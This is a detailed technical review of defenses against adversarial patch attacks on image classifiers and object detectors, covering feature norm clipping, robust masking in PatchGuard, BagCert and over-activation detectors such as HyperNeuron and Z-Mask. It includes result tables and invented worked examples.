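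The other defenses in the same test scored far lower. Local Gradients Smoothing kept only about 1% adversarial accuracy on ResNet-50 once the attacker accounted for its smoothing step. Digital Watermarking, which erases the image regions that most affect the network's output, kept 32% to 33% but cut clean accuracy to 42.4%. Its erasing step has no usable gradient, so the attack ran the step in the forward pass and skipped it when computing gradients.

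Yu and colleagues compared FNC with *PatchGuard*, which masks a suspicious window in the last feature map. Xiang and colleagues designed *PatchGuard* for networks with small receptive fields, in which the window can contain everything the patch affects. Yu and colleagues ran it on ordinary networks with a window of 4 by 4 locations, which is too small to contain everything a patch affects there. On ResNet-50 it reached 67.0% clean accuracy and 31.6% to 33.8% adversarial accuracy. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but argue that networks with small receptive fields perform poorly on large datasets. Their results show that FNC suits an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 better than *PatchGuard* does, but they did not test *PatchGuard* on the networks it was designed for.

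The two performed equally on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues used a ResNet-110 with "dog" as the target, and also tested Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA), a form of adversarial training that puts optimized rectangles on the training images. According to jschenthu, the patches covered 10% of the image.

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy, Brown attack | Adversarial accuracy, LaVAN |
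|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| *PatchGuard* | 92.5% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| DOA | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.8% |
| FNC, α = 1.2 | 92.7% | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| FNC with DOA | 91.9% | 68.0% | 67.3% |

Against the Brown attack, clipping alone adds 26.6 points of accuracy, DOA alone adds 18.8, and the two together add 39.9. This is most of the 45.4-point sum, so the two defenses seem to protect largely different images. The accuracy floor is higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet because one CIFAR-10 test image in ten is a dog. Even a patch that always produces "dog" leaves about 10% accuracy, unless the test excludes those images.

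### Choosing α and the number of layers

Yu and colleagues varied α and the number of FNC layers on ResNet-50 under the LaVAN attack. When they varied the number of layers, they always kept the one after the last block and spaced the others evenly. Clean accuracy rose as they raised α or removed layers, because both changes reduce clipping. Adversarial accuracy fell when α was too large or there were too few layers. They recommend using many layers and an α between 1.0 and 1.1.

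The advice to use many layers fits the invented example, where a single pass leaves a very strong patch well above average and a second pass removes most of what remains. The recommended α is low. At α = 1, FNC shortens every vector longer than average, on clean images as well as patched ones, so it evens out the lengths across the whole map rather than removing only rare outliers. The network still loses only a few points of clean accuracy, which suggests that it relies mostly on the directions of its feature vectors, at least once BatchNorm has new statistics.

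The target class made a modest difference. Adversarial accuracy was 58.3% for toaster, 57.5% for black swan, 63.3% for water jug and 55.7% for paper towel. An attacker who could choose among these four would pick paper towel, so 55.7% is a better measure of the defense against that attacker than the toaster figure. Others of the thousand classes may lower accuracy further.

### Limits on single activations

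FNC limits the length of a whole feature vector. A simpler method is to cap each activation at a fixed value, which some networks already do for other reasons. MobileNet-V2 normally uses ReLU6, which sets negative activations to 0 and activations above 6 to 6. Without FNC, its accuracy still fell below 5% under both attacks. That is better than ResNet-50's 0.3%, and ReLU6 may explain part of the difference, but the two networks differ in many other ways.

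Capping each activation only weakly limits the length of a feature vector, because the vector has many channels. The last feature map of MobileNet-V2 has 1,280 channels, and ReLU6 caps each at 6, so the norm can reach 6√1280, or about 215. A patch can therefore produce a very long vector by raising many channels moderately. The blocks of MobileNet-V2 also end in a linear layer without ReLU6, so the vectors passed between blocks have no such limit.

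The dog-and-toaster map is a small example of this. A limit of 6 on each channel would turn the patched vector (1, 9) into (1, 6) and restore "dog". But if a third channel supported toaster as strongly as the second, the patch could set both to 6. The patched location would then favour toaster by 3 × (6 + 6 − 1) = 33 points, more than the 18-point lead that the three clean locations give dog.

ReLU6 caps the largest activations and leaves the smaller ones unchanged, which changes the direction of the feature vector. FNC preserves the direction because it multiplies every channel by the same number. This distorts clean features less, but FNC leaves a vector of ordinary length unchanged even if a single channel dominates it.

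### From clipping to suppressing

In their journal paper, Yu and colleagues extend feature norm clipping (FNC) to feature norm suppressing (FNS). FNC shortens every vector that exceeds the limit to the same length, while FNS can make the output shorter as the input gets longer. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, describe FNS as rescaling the norm with "non-increasing functions".

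The code by jschenthu has three versions, FNS-C, FNS-E and FNS-G. Each takes a decay rate and a threshold expressed as a multiple of the mean norm.

| Version | CIFAR-10: threshold, decay | ImageNet: threshold, decay | VOC07 detector: threshold, decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNS-C | 1.2, 1.0 | 1.1, 1.0 | 1.35, 1.0 |
| FNS-E | 1.25, 1.5 | 1.15, 1.5 | 1.4, 1.5 |
| FNS-G | 1.25, 2.0 | 1.13, 2.0 | 1.4, 2.0 |

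The instructions give no formulas, but the settings indicate what each variant probably does. FNS-C and FNS-E use the same program, whose name contains "exp", and FNS-C sets the decay to 1.0. An exponential with base 1 is constant, so FNS-C should be ordinary clipping, and its thresholds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet match values of α from the first paper. FNS-E presumably applies an exponential decay beyond the threshold. FNS-G has a program or option called "gaussian", which suggests a decay shaped like a bell curve.

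One pair of functions that would fit, though the real ones may scale the exponent differently, is the following. Let r be a vector's norm divided by the mean, c the threshold and d the decay rate. For r above c, the new ratio would be

- FNS-E: c · d^−(r − c)
- FNS-G: c · d^−(r − c)²

With the ImageNet settings, FNS-C would shorten a vector three times as long as the mean to 1.1 times the mean, FNS-E to 0.54 and FNS-G to 0.10. Both decaying versions would shorten a vector at 1.5 times the mean to about the mean. The Gaussian therefore shortens vectors much more severely far above the threshold than close to it. In the first invented map, one pass of this exponential would shorten the patched vectors from 100 to about 0.2, so raising the mean would not help the patch.

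An attacker would then do best with feature vectors near the threshold length, since longer ones would weaken the patch. But the defense would also weaken long vectors from real objects, which may explain why FNS-E and FNS-G use a slightly higher threshold than FNS-C on all three datasets.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping and FNS independently, mainly against targeted universal perturbations that slightly change every pixel of an image. Neither defense helped much. The attack still produced its target class 55.9% of the time with clipping and 62.3% with FNS, compared with 79.4% in their main test without a defense. Adversarial accuracy stayed at about 15%. Clean accuracy also fell by 7.3 points with clipping and 1.3 points with FNS.

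The theory behind FNC predicts this failure, since a perturbation spread over the whole image can succeed with small changes everywhere, leaving no long vectors to shorten. Sun and colleagues found instead that activity in deep layers was unusually concentrated in a few units. Neither method corrects this imbalance, because each multiplies all the channels at a location by the same number. Yu and colleagues claim protection only against patches that are small relative to the image, so the test shows a limit of their method but does not contradict their results.

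FNC's effectiveness also depends on the network's architecture. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), which proposes a competing defense, found that FNC gave respectable accuracy on Inception-v3 when the attacker optimized against it, but protected Swin-S, a vision transformer, less well. The paper suggests that the clipping rule is specific to convolutional networks.

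### Clipping in object detectors

The code by jschenthu applies all three versions of FNS to a detector, using 416 × 416 pixel images, although a patch that hides a person does not necessarily produce long feature vectors.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) independently tested plain clipping in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*. They clipped the feature maps of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies them, and placed patches on the people in a set of pedestrian photographs. They scored the detector by average precision, which ranges from 0% to 100% and is higher when the detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms.

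At the standard patch size, where the patch's edge is 20% of the diagonal of the person's bounding box, the undefended detector scored 37.3%. The clipped detector scored at least 53%, even against patches that Zhang and colleagues optimized through the clipping layers. So FNC also protected a detector, although Yu and colleagues derived it for classifiers.

The protection disappeared as the patches grew. At 1.5 times the standard width, when each detector faced patches optimized for it, the clipped detector did no better than the undefended one. The clipped detector still scored over 60% against patches optimized for the undefended detector, so a test with only those patches would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to a larger space of possible patches, but they kept every patch at 300 by 300 pixels, so the attacker never had more pixels to choose.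 A patch 1.5 times as wide has 2.25 times the area, so it covers more of the person and affects more of the locations that enter the mean. Either effect could weaken clipping.

In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues optimized a texture covering the shirt and trousers of a three-dimensional model of a person. The clipped detector scored 89.1% with a random texture, 7.6% with a texture optimized for the undefended detector, and 0.9% with one optimized for the clipped detector. On FCOS, a detector that predicts boxes in a single stage, the last figure was 0.15%.

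They then printed the textures on cloth, had two people wear the clothes, and filmed them turning in a circle. Clothes designed for the undefended detector hid the wearer in 96.1% of the frames without clipping and 95.3% with it. Clipping helped against clothes designed for an adversarially trained detector, lowering the share from 68.0% to 46.9%. Clothes designed for the clipped detector hid the wearer from it in 99.2% of the frames.

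## Limiting what any one image region can add to the vote

Feature norm clipping has no proof that it withstands every patch. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) broke most of the image-repair defenses they tried with simple white-box attacks, then proposed the first certified defense against patches in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Their method computes the range of values each activation could take under any patch, which requires too much computation for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it certified only about 30% of the images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 47.8% clean accuracy.

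Robust aggregation takes less computation. It combines the local evidence so that a few corrupted locations cannot determine the result. The proof then depends only on how many locations a patch can reach and the rule for combining their evidence.

### Replacing the mean

Global average pooling offers no such protection, because one corrupted score, if large enough, can move a mean to any value.

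In an invented example, nine locations lie in a row, and a patch corrupts the third and fourth, where the evidence for "dog" was strongest.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, clean | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toaster, clean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, patched | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toaster, patched | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

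The next table shows the results of applying six rules to these scores. The trimmed mean drops each class's two highest and two lowest scores. In the majority vote, each location gives one vote to its higher-scoring class. For each class separately, masking removes the pair of neighbouring locations with the most evidence and adds up the rest.

| Rule | Clean, dog : toaster | Patched, dog : toaster | Answer with patch |
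|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3 : 0.7 | 1.9 : 9.4 | Toaster |
| Clip scores at 7, then add | 30 : 6 | 17 : 19 | Toaster |
| Median | 4 : 1 | 2 : 1 | Dog |
| Trimmed mean | 3.4 : 0.8 | 1.6 : 1.0 | Dog |
| Majority vote | 7 : 2 | 5 : 4 | Dog |
| Masking | 17 : 4 | 8 : 5 | Dog |

If the patch raised its two toaster scores from 40 to 4,000, only the mean would change. Clipping at 7, the highest clean score, fails here because the patch still adds 14 points to toaster. A cap of 5 would restore the dog prediction, 17 to 15, but would also cut the dog evidence on the clean image from 30 to 27.

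The median and the majority vote do well because the dog fills most of the row. If it filled only three of the nine locations, the median dog score would be 0 and toaster would win the vote on the clean image. Real photographs often have this problem. ResNet-50, for example, made many wrong local predictions on clean ImageNet images.

Xiang and colleagues suggest the median and the truncated mean for future work, partly because some such rules need no estimate of the patch's size. They also tested *PatchGuard* on ImageNette with one vote per location instead of the scores. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and certified accuracy against 1% patches fell from 89.0% to 77.3%. They attribute the drops to training, since their network had learned to classify by adding up scores.

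### How many locations a patch can reach

Every rule in the table except the mean relies on the patch reaching only a few locations. An ordinary ResNet-50 does not guarantee this, because a patch can affect every location of its last feature map, at least slightly. A proof has to allow for all these effects, and a mask large enough to cover them would remove the whole map.

Certified defenses of this type therefore use networks with small receptive fields, often BagNet. Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet to make classifications easier to explain (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019). It adds up evidence from small regions of the image and ignores how they are arranged. With regions about 32 pixels wide, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

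The formula for the number of locations within a patch's reach comes from counting. Along one axis, a receptive field r pixels wide overlaps a patch p pixels wide if the field's left edge is at any of p + r − 1 positions. The fields start s pixels apart (the stride), so the patch overlaps at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the earlier example of a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field and a stride of 8, this is 48/8 = 6, so the patch reaches at most 36 of the 676 locations, or about 5% of the map. With a 9-pixel receptive field it could reach 25 locations, and with a 33-pixel field 64.

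A smaller receptive field limits how many features a patch can corrupt, but each feature then draws on less of the image. Xiang and colleagues tested BagNet as the backbone for *PatchGuard* with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 6.2% of the image, shrinking the field from 33 to 9 pixels raised certified accuracy from 20.6% to 37.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 75.0%. On ImageNette, with 2% patches, the 17-pixel version had the highest certified accuracy, at 86.7%, compared with 86.0% for the 33-pixel version.

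Another way to get small receptive fields is to cut the image into strips or squares and classify each piece separately with an ordinary network. De-randomized Smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, does this and takes a majority vote. It is slow because each piece needs its own pass through the network. In Xiang and colleagues' timing, one image took 388 milliseconds, compared with 12 for BagNet.

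### Clipped BagNet

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, kept BagNet's sum but limited each term. Their defense replaces every local score u with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0 and a score of 40 becomes 0.76. The curve then flattens, so raising a score from 100 to 1,000 gains the attacker almost nothing.

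The patch can at worst push the target class close to 1 and the true class close to −1 at each location it reaches. If it reaches k locations, the target class gains a lead of at most 2k from them. The defense therefore certifies an image if the true class leads by more than 2k in total over the remaining locations. If k is 36, the true class must lead by more than 72 over the 640 clean locations.

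The curve also compresses the evidence from clean locations, which makes an average lead of 0.11 per location harder to achieve. At a clean location where dog scores 10 and toaster 0, the clipped scores differ by only 0.30. A corrupted location can subtract 2 from dog's lead, so it takes nearly seven such clean locations to offset it.

A tighter limit also lowers the clean accuracy of a small-field network more than that of an ordinary one. Xiang and colleagues measured this by capping the local scores of undefended networks. On ImageNette, restricting the scores to between 0 and 5 lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 99.6% to 99.0%. BagNet dropped from 95.9% to 87.9% with 17-pixel fields, and from 92.5% to 73.8% with 9-pixel fields. They explain that few small regions give the right answer on their own, so those few need high scores to outweigh the rest. A cap lowers those high scores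 and removes the lead they give the correct answer.

### Robust masking in PatchGuard

*PatchGuard* lets scores grow without limit and instead removes the region that contributes most to each class. Its algorithm, robust masking, has four steps:

1. Compute a score for every class at every location, and set negative scores to zero.
2. For each class, slide a window of w by w locations over the map and find the position where the scores add up to the most.
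3. Set the scores in that window to zero for that class. Different classes can lose different windows.
4. Add up the remaining scores for each class and predict the class with the highest total.

The first step, clipping negative scores to zero, is necessary because an attacker could otherwise drive the true class's scores under the patch to a huge negative number. After clipping, the worst the patch can do to the true class at any location is reduce its score to zero. Ignoring negative evidence lowers BagNet's clean accuracy on ImageNette by only 0.4 points.

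The algorithm removes a window even when the image has no patch, which usually takes away some of the best evidence for the right answer. To see how much this matters, Xiang and colleagues removed a 6 by 6 window at every possible position in BagNet's maps of ImageNette images. Accuracy averaged 95.8% over all positions, compared with 95.9% for the complete maps. Large objects leave evidence in more than one window, and ImageNette's ten classes are easy to tell apart.

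### The four cases of the proof

The proof limits the total that a wrong class can reach. Call the window that contains every location the patch can affect the patched window. Let t be the wrong class's evidence outside it, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside, which the attacker chooses freely. Let e′ be the evidence in the window that the defense removes. The class ends up with t + e − e′, and there are four possibilities:

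- The defense removes exactly the patched window. Then e′ = e, and the total is t.
- It removes a window that does not overlap the patched one. It does this only if that window contains at least as much evidence, so e′ ≥ e and the total is at most t.
- It removes a window that partly overlaps the patched one. Let q₁ be the clean evidence it removes, q₂ the evidence in the overlap and q₃ the patch's evidence that it misses. The removed window has at least as much evidence as the patched one, so q₁ + q₂ ≥ q₂ + q₃, which means q₃ ≤ q₁. The total is t + q₃ − q₁, again at most t.
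- It removes nothing. This can happen if the defender sets a threshold T and removes a window only when it holds more than that share of the class's evidence. In this case e/(e + t) ≤ T, and the total is at most t/(1 − T).

*PatchGuard* sets T to zero by default, so a wrong class never ends up with more than t. If a patch adds a lot of toaster evidence, the defense removes the patch's own window and all of that evidence with it. If the patch adds less, its evidence may remain, but the defense then removes at least as much toaster evidence elsewhere. In the nine-location example, toaster ends up with 5 points whether the patch gives it 40 at each location or only 1.

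A higher threshold would leave more clean images untouched but greatly reduce certified accuracy. On ImageNette with 2% patches, *PatchGuard* has 95.0% clean and 86.7% certified accuracy at T = 0. Setting T = 1, which turns the removal off, raises clean accuracy by half a percentage point and lowers certified accuracy to zero.

The proof also requires the lowest total the true class can have. In the worst case, the patch wipes out the true class's evidence in its own window, and the defense then masks the strongest remaining window. In the example, the patch reduces the total for dog from 30 to 17, and masking removes another 9, leaving 8.

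To certify a clean image, the defender repeats this comparison for every position of the patched window and every wrong class. The image passes if the true class's lowest total is never below a wrong class's highest. In the example, the margin is smallest when the patch covers locations 2 and 3, and dog still wins there by 8 to 6. No patch that reaches two neighbouring locations can therefore change the prediction to toaster, whatever its pixels. The defender doesn't need to run any attacks, and the guarantee covers untargeted attacks because the comparison includes every wrong class.

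### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues compared the three aggregation methods on ImageNet against a square patch at any position, including on top of the object.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PatchGuard* with BagNet | 54.1–55.1% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| De-randomized Smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
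| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

*PatchGuard*'s clean accuracy is about 55% and varies slightly with patch size, because a larger patch requires a larger mask. An undefended ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%, while BagNet without any defense reaches 56.5%. Small receptive fields therefore account for almost 20 points of the gap, and masking for only one or two more.

The clipped network loses more than three quarters of its certified accuracy as the patch grows from 1% to 3% of the image, while *PatchGuard* loses about two fifths. By the formula for w, the number of locations the patch can reach rises from 25 to 36 to 49, so the lead that clipping requires roughly doubles, from 50 to 98.

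The low figures on ImageNet are partly due to its many similar classes. *PatchGuard*'s certified accuracy against 2% patches is 26.0% when the true class must have the highest total, but 52.9% when it only has to be among the top five. On ImageNette, it is 86.7% under the stricter requirement.

### Why removing the window protects more than bounding each vote

A cap makes the patch's votes smaller but still counts them. Suppose each location can give each class either 0 or 1, and the true class leads by L votes in the locations outside the patched window. If votes are only bounded, the patch can add k votes for the wrong class, where k is the number of locations in the window, so the proof requires L to exceed k. Masking leaves the wrong class with no net gain, and the only further loss is the true class's strongest remaining window, which the defense also removes. That window holds at most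 k votes, and usually fewer, because few objects get a vote at every location.

Masking can therefore certify every image that the bounded vote certifies, and some others. The advantage is greatest when the evidence for the true class is spread over the map, because no single window holds much of it. If nearly all of the evidence lies in one window, the patch can cover that window, and neither rule helps.

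The published gap overstates the advantage of masking, however, because the networks were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs conventionally. Xiang and colleagues trained BagNet for 20 additional epochs (passes through the training images) while hiding the window with the most evidence for the true class, so that it learned to find evidence elsewhere. The next table separates the effects of masking and training for 2% patches on ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% patches on CIFAR-10.

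| Certified accuracy | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, conventional training | 7.1% | 60.9% | 9.3% |
| Masking, conventional training | 13.3% | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Masking, training with hidden windows | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

The change of rule accounts for about a third of the 18.9-point gap on ImageNet and almost all of the gap on ImageNette. Training accounts for the rest of the ImageNet gap. Nobody in this comparison trained a clipped network with hidden windows, so it is unknown how much of the ImageNet gap would remain with that training.

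Bounded votes work better than masking against several patches at once. Masking removes one window per class, so a second patch in another part of the image survives. A defender could instead remove the highest-scoring locations one by one, anywhere in the image, but this removes more evidence for the true class, so it certifies fewer images. With a cap, the number of patches hardly matters, and the defender only has to count the total number of locations they reach. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which builds such a classifier into a defense for object detectors, uses clipping by default and notes that robust masking is weak against several patches.

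The patch's shape matters less. Xiang and colleagues tested rectangles covering about 4.5% of an ImageNet image, fitting a mask to each. Certified accuracy was 14.2% for a 48-pixel square and between 11.7% and 15.3% for the others, including strips nine times as long as they were wide. The defender must know the shape in advance, though, because it determines the window.

### BagCert

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, introduced BagCert, which trains a network from the start to produce bounded votes. The network resembles BagNet, but its last layer is a step function that turns each local score into 1 if it is zero or higher and 0 otherwise. One location may vote for several classes or for none. The network adds up the votes for each class.

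A step function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Metzen and Yatsura use the step to compute the votes but replace it with a smooth S-shaped curve to compute gradients. The training objective is the true class's average lead over its strongest rival, capped at a margin M. On ImageNet they set M to 0.25, which corresponds to a patch that can affect an eighth of the map.

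On CIFAR-10, networks trained reliably when a softmax replaced the step function, but their accuracy was lower. A softmax forces each location's votes to add up to one, and a tiny region often fits several classes, which probably explains the drop. When the smooth curve replaced the step function, four of five training runs ended up no better than guessing.

BagCert can use either of two tests to certify an image. The simpler one, which De-randomized Smoothing also uses, requires the true class's total lead to exceed 2k. This allows for the loss of k correct votes and the gain of k wrong ones, as if the attacker could choose any k locations. The stricter test accounts for where the patch is and requires the lead outside the patched window to exceed k for each position.

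An example from Xiang and colleagues shows the difference. Eleven locations in a row vote C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, where C is correct and W is wrong, and a patch can reach three neighbours. The correct answer leads by 8 − 3 = 5 votes. Flipping three correct votes would reduce that lead by 2 × 3 = 6, so the simpler test fails. But any three neighbours include one vote that is already wrong, so the patch can change only two correct votes, and the correct answer still wins by 6 to 5. Taking position into account raised BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% for the same network, against patches covering 2% of the image.

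Metzen and Yatsura report that BagCert beat all earlier defenses, but they took *PatchGuard*'s figures from its first preprint. The later version reports 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet, higher than BagCert's 22.9%. BagCert did better on CIFAR-10 against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy. *PatchGuard* certified 47.3% with BagNet and 57.7% with a network that classifies strips of the image. BagCert certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds, while De-randomized Smoothing on square pieces took 788 seconds.

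Masking can certify every image that a bounded vote can, so combining BagCert's training with *PatchGuard*'s masking rule looks promising. Metzen and Yatsura propose this as future work. It would need a new training objective, because BagCert's rewards the lead that the vote-counting test requires.

They also attacked BagCert to see how much the proof understates its robustness. For each image, they chose the position and target class that their test rated most dangerous and optimized a patch there for 100 steps. The patch usually flipped votes in the middle of its window, but votes near the edge, where it covers only a corner of each receptive field, were much harder to flip. The proof assumes that all votes in the window are lost. The edge makes up more of the window in networks with larger receptive fields, so the proof is probably more pessimistic for them. This agrees with their finding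 that networks with slightly larger fields did better under attack than certified accuracy suggested.

### Later work

Some later defenses also combine local evidence. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), *PatchGuard++* applies a mask at every position of BagNet's feature map and compares the resulting predictions. It raises an alarm when the pattern of predictions indicates a patch, since detecting a patch is easier than recovering the correct label. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman (2022) applied the majority vote to transformers but acknowledged that certified guarantees tend to be modest and come with significant drawbacks.

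Methods that mask parts of the image before it enters the network have since taken the lead in certified classification. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends certified defenses to images with several labels, calls *PatchCleanser* the state of the art. A mask over the patch removes it before any layer can spread its influence, so these defenses don't need small receptive fields and can use the most accurate network available. On ImageNet, against patches covering 2% of the image, *PatchCleanser*'s certified accuracy is higher than even *PatchGuard*'s clean accuracy.

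Voting still has one advantage over *PatchCleanser* on images that already carry a patch. *MRCert* notes that *PatchCleanser*'s certificate requires the network to give the same label with and without masks. If a patch has fooled the network, covering it changes the label, so the certificate fails even when the defense recovers the right answer. A vote with a large enough lead can pass its test even on a patched image, though voting methods have lower clean accuracy. *MRCert* certifies patched images using masks instead of votes, by applying up to four masks and running separate tests for clean and patched inputs. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it reached 35.1% certified accuracy on patched images, where the earlier defense PatchCURE failed completely.

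In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) try to certify networks without changing how they combine evidence. They divide the image into groups of pixels and let the attacker alter a few groups, each by a limited amount. Checking every choice of groups would take too long, so they instead set one budget for the total change across all groups. This budget allows every attack that the original limits allowed and some others, so a network that passes is also safe against the original attacks. They verified 91% of the samples for an adversarially trained network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. Their example images are of handwritten digits, though, and the limit on each group's change excludes much of what a printed patch can do.

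## Using over-activation to find and mask the patch

Feature norm clipping shortens long feature vectors in every image, whether or not a patch caused them. A defender can instead treat over-activation as evidence that a patch is present. If an image's activations exceed a set threshold, the defense either rejects the image or masks the suspicious region and runs the network again. Otherwise, it leaves the image unchanged.

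Clipping and masking fail in different ways. In the earlier dog-and-toaster map, the three clean locations give dog a lead of 18 points, and the patched vector (1, 9) has a norm of 9.1. Clipping at the mean norm leaves dog about 7 points ahead, because the shortened vector still counts toward toaster. A defense that masks every vector longer than 7 would remove the patched one and restore the lead of 18. But it would miss a patch that produced the vector (0, 6.5), which gives toaster 19.5 points, enough to win. Clipping would cut that to about 10.

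A patch that stays under the detection threshold keeps its full strength, whereas clipping weakens any patch with long vectors. Clipping also lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. Thresholding leaves most clean images unchanged, but a false alarm can hide a real object or make the user lose the whole image.

### Scoring a whole layer

The simplest detectors reduce one layer to a single number. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) describe their group's earlier detector, FPDA, in *Defending from Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*. FPDA adds up the activations of one layer and compares the sum with a threshold. The group built it for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel.

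They describe HyperNeuron as a sum too, but its calculation is more selective. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, compute it in four steps:

1. Summarize each channel of the chosen layer by one number, either the mean or the standard deviation of its activations over the grid.
2. Convert that number to a z-score: subtract its average over clean images and divide by its standard deviation over the same images.
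3. Average only the highest z-scores, those of the channels that deviate most.
4. Flag the image if this average exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that a chosen share of clean images, here 5%, trigger it.

For ResNet-50, Co and colleagues computed the clean averages from 50,000 training images, then looked for the layer and summary that best separated patched images from clean ones. For patches, the best was the standard deviation in the last of the 16 residual blocks. The standard deviation suits patches because a patch affects few locations. If a channel has activation 1 at all 49 locations and a patch raises four of them to 10, the mean rises only from 1 to 1.7, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.5.

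For perturbations that slightly change every pixel, the mean at an earlier block worked best. The next table shows the results on patched images for each setting alone and for an alarm from either one.

| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | No defense | Mean, earlier block | Standard deviation, last block | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched images misclassified without an alarm | 88.7% | 86.6% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
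| Clean images classified correctly without an alarm | 76.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% | 72.9% |

The mean at the earlier block detects almost no patches, although it works well against perturbations of the whole image. A defender who calibrated the detector on those perturbations alone would have almost no protection against a printed patch.

Detection also weakens as the patch shrinks. Co and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. HyperNeuron's AUC was above 0.9 for patches covering at least 8% of the image, but dropped to a range starting at 0.8 for patches covering 4%. FNC's ImageNet tests used patches covering 5%, close to the size at which HyperNeuron becomes less reliable.

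Running both settings adds 0.86 milliseconds per image, while SentiNet, an earlier patch detector, takes about two seconds on similar hardware. SentiNet found 98.5% of patches covering about a quarter of the image, with false alarms on 4.8% of clean images. In a similar test, HyperNeuron found 94.9%, with false alarms on 5.0%.

The 11% in the table can't be compared directly with FNC's adversarial accuracy of about 59%, because HyperNeuron discards the images it flags. With FNC, the network still classifies most patched images correctly, while with HyperNeuron the user usually gets no class for them. As Co and colleagues point out, a defense that always outputs a class will make at least as many errors under attack as it does on clean images, which is 23.9% for ResNet-50. A detector can get below that figure only by withholding the class for some images. An attacker who only wants to stop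 a car from reading a sign may be satisfied with a patch that triggers the detector.

### How Z-Mask locates the patch

Covering the patch avoids this problem, but the defender has to know where the patch is. HyperNeuron discards the patch's position because it summarizes each channel over the whole grid, while Rossolini and colleagues' method, Z-Mask, preserves that position.

Z-Mask first converts every activation to a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of its channel over 500 clean images. A single high z-score means little, since an edge or a reflection can cause one. A patch should produce a connected region of them. Z-Mask looks for such regions by averaging the z-scores over a large window around each location, then over smaller and smaller windows. It multiplies each new map by the one before. With z for the map of z-scores and poolᵢ for the averaging in round i,

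aᵢ = poolᵢ(z) ⊙ aᵢ₋₁ / max|aᵢ₋₁|

where a₀ is 1 everywhere. The division scales the previous map so that its largest value is 1. Large windows find the rough area of the patch, and the smaller ones sharpen its outline.

An invented one-dimensional example shows the effect. One isolated location has a z-score of 8, and farther along, four adjacent locations have z-scores of 4. All other locations have z-scores of 0. The two windows are 5 and 3 locations wide.

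| Step | Isolated location | Middle of the group of four |
|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 8 | 4 |
| Average over 5 locations | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Average over 3 locations | 2.7 | 4 |
| Final value, after scaling and multiplying | 1.3 | 4 |

The isolated location starts twice as high as the group and ends a third as high. Z-Mask then averages the absolute values over all channels to produce one heatmap per layer. Because the values are absolute, unusually low activity also stands out. This could help against a patch that hides an object by suppressing its features, though such a patch doesn't necessarily push activations below their clean average.

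Z-Mask combines the heatmaps of several early layers into a shallow map S by taking the highest value at each pixel, and builds a deep map D the same way from a second set of layers. Rossolini and colleagues found that early layers outline a region accurately but also respond to harmless ones. Later layers distinguish adversarial regions better but blur their outlines. Z-Mask therefore uses D to determine which parts of S are reliable.

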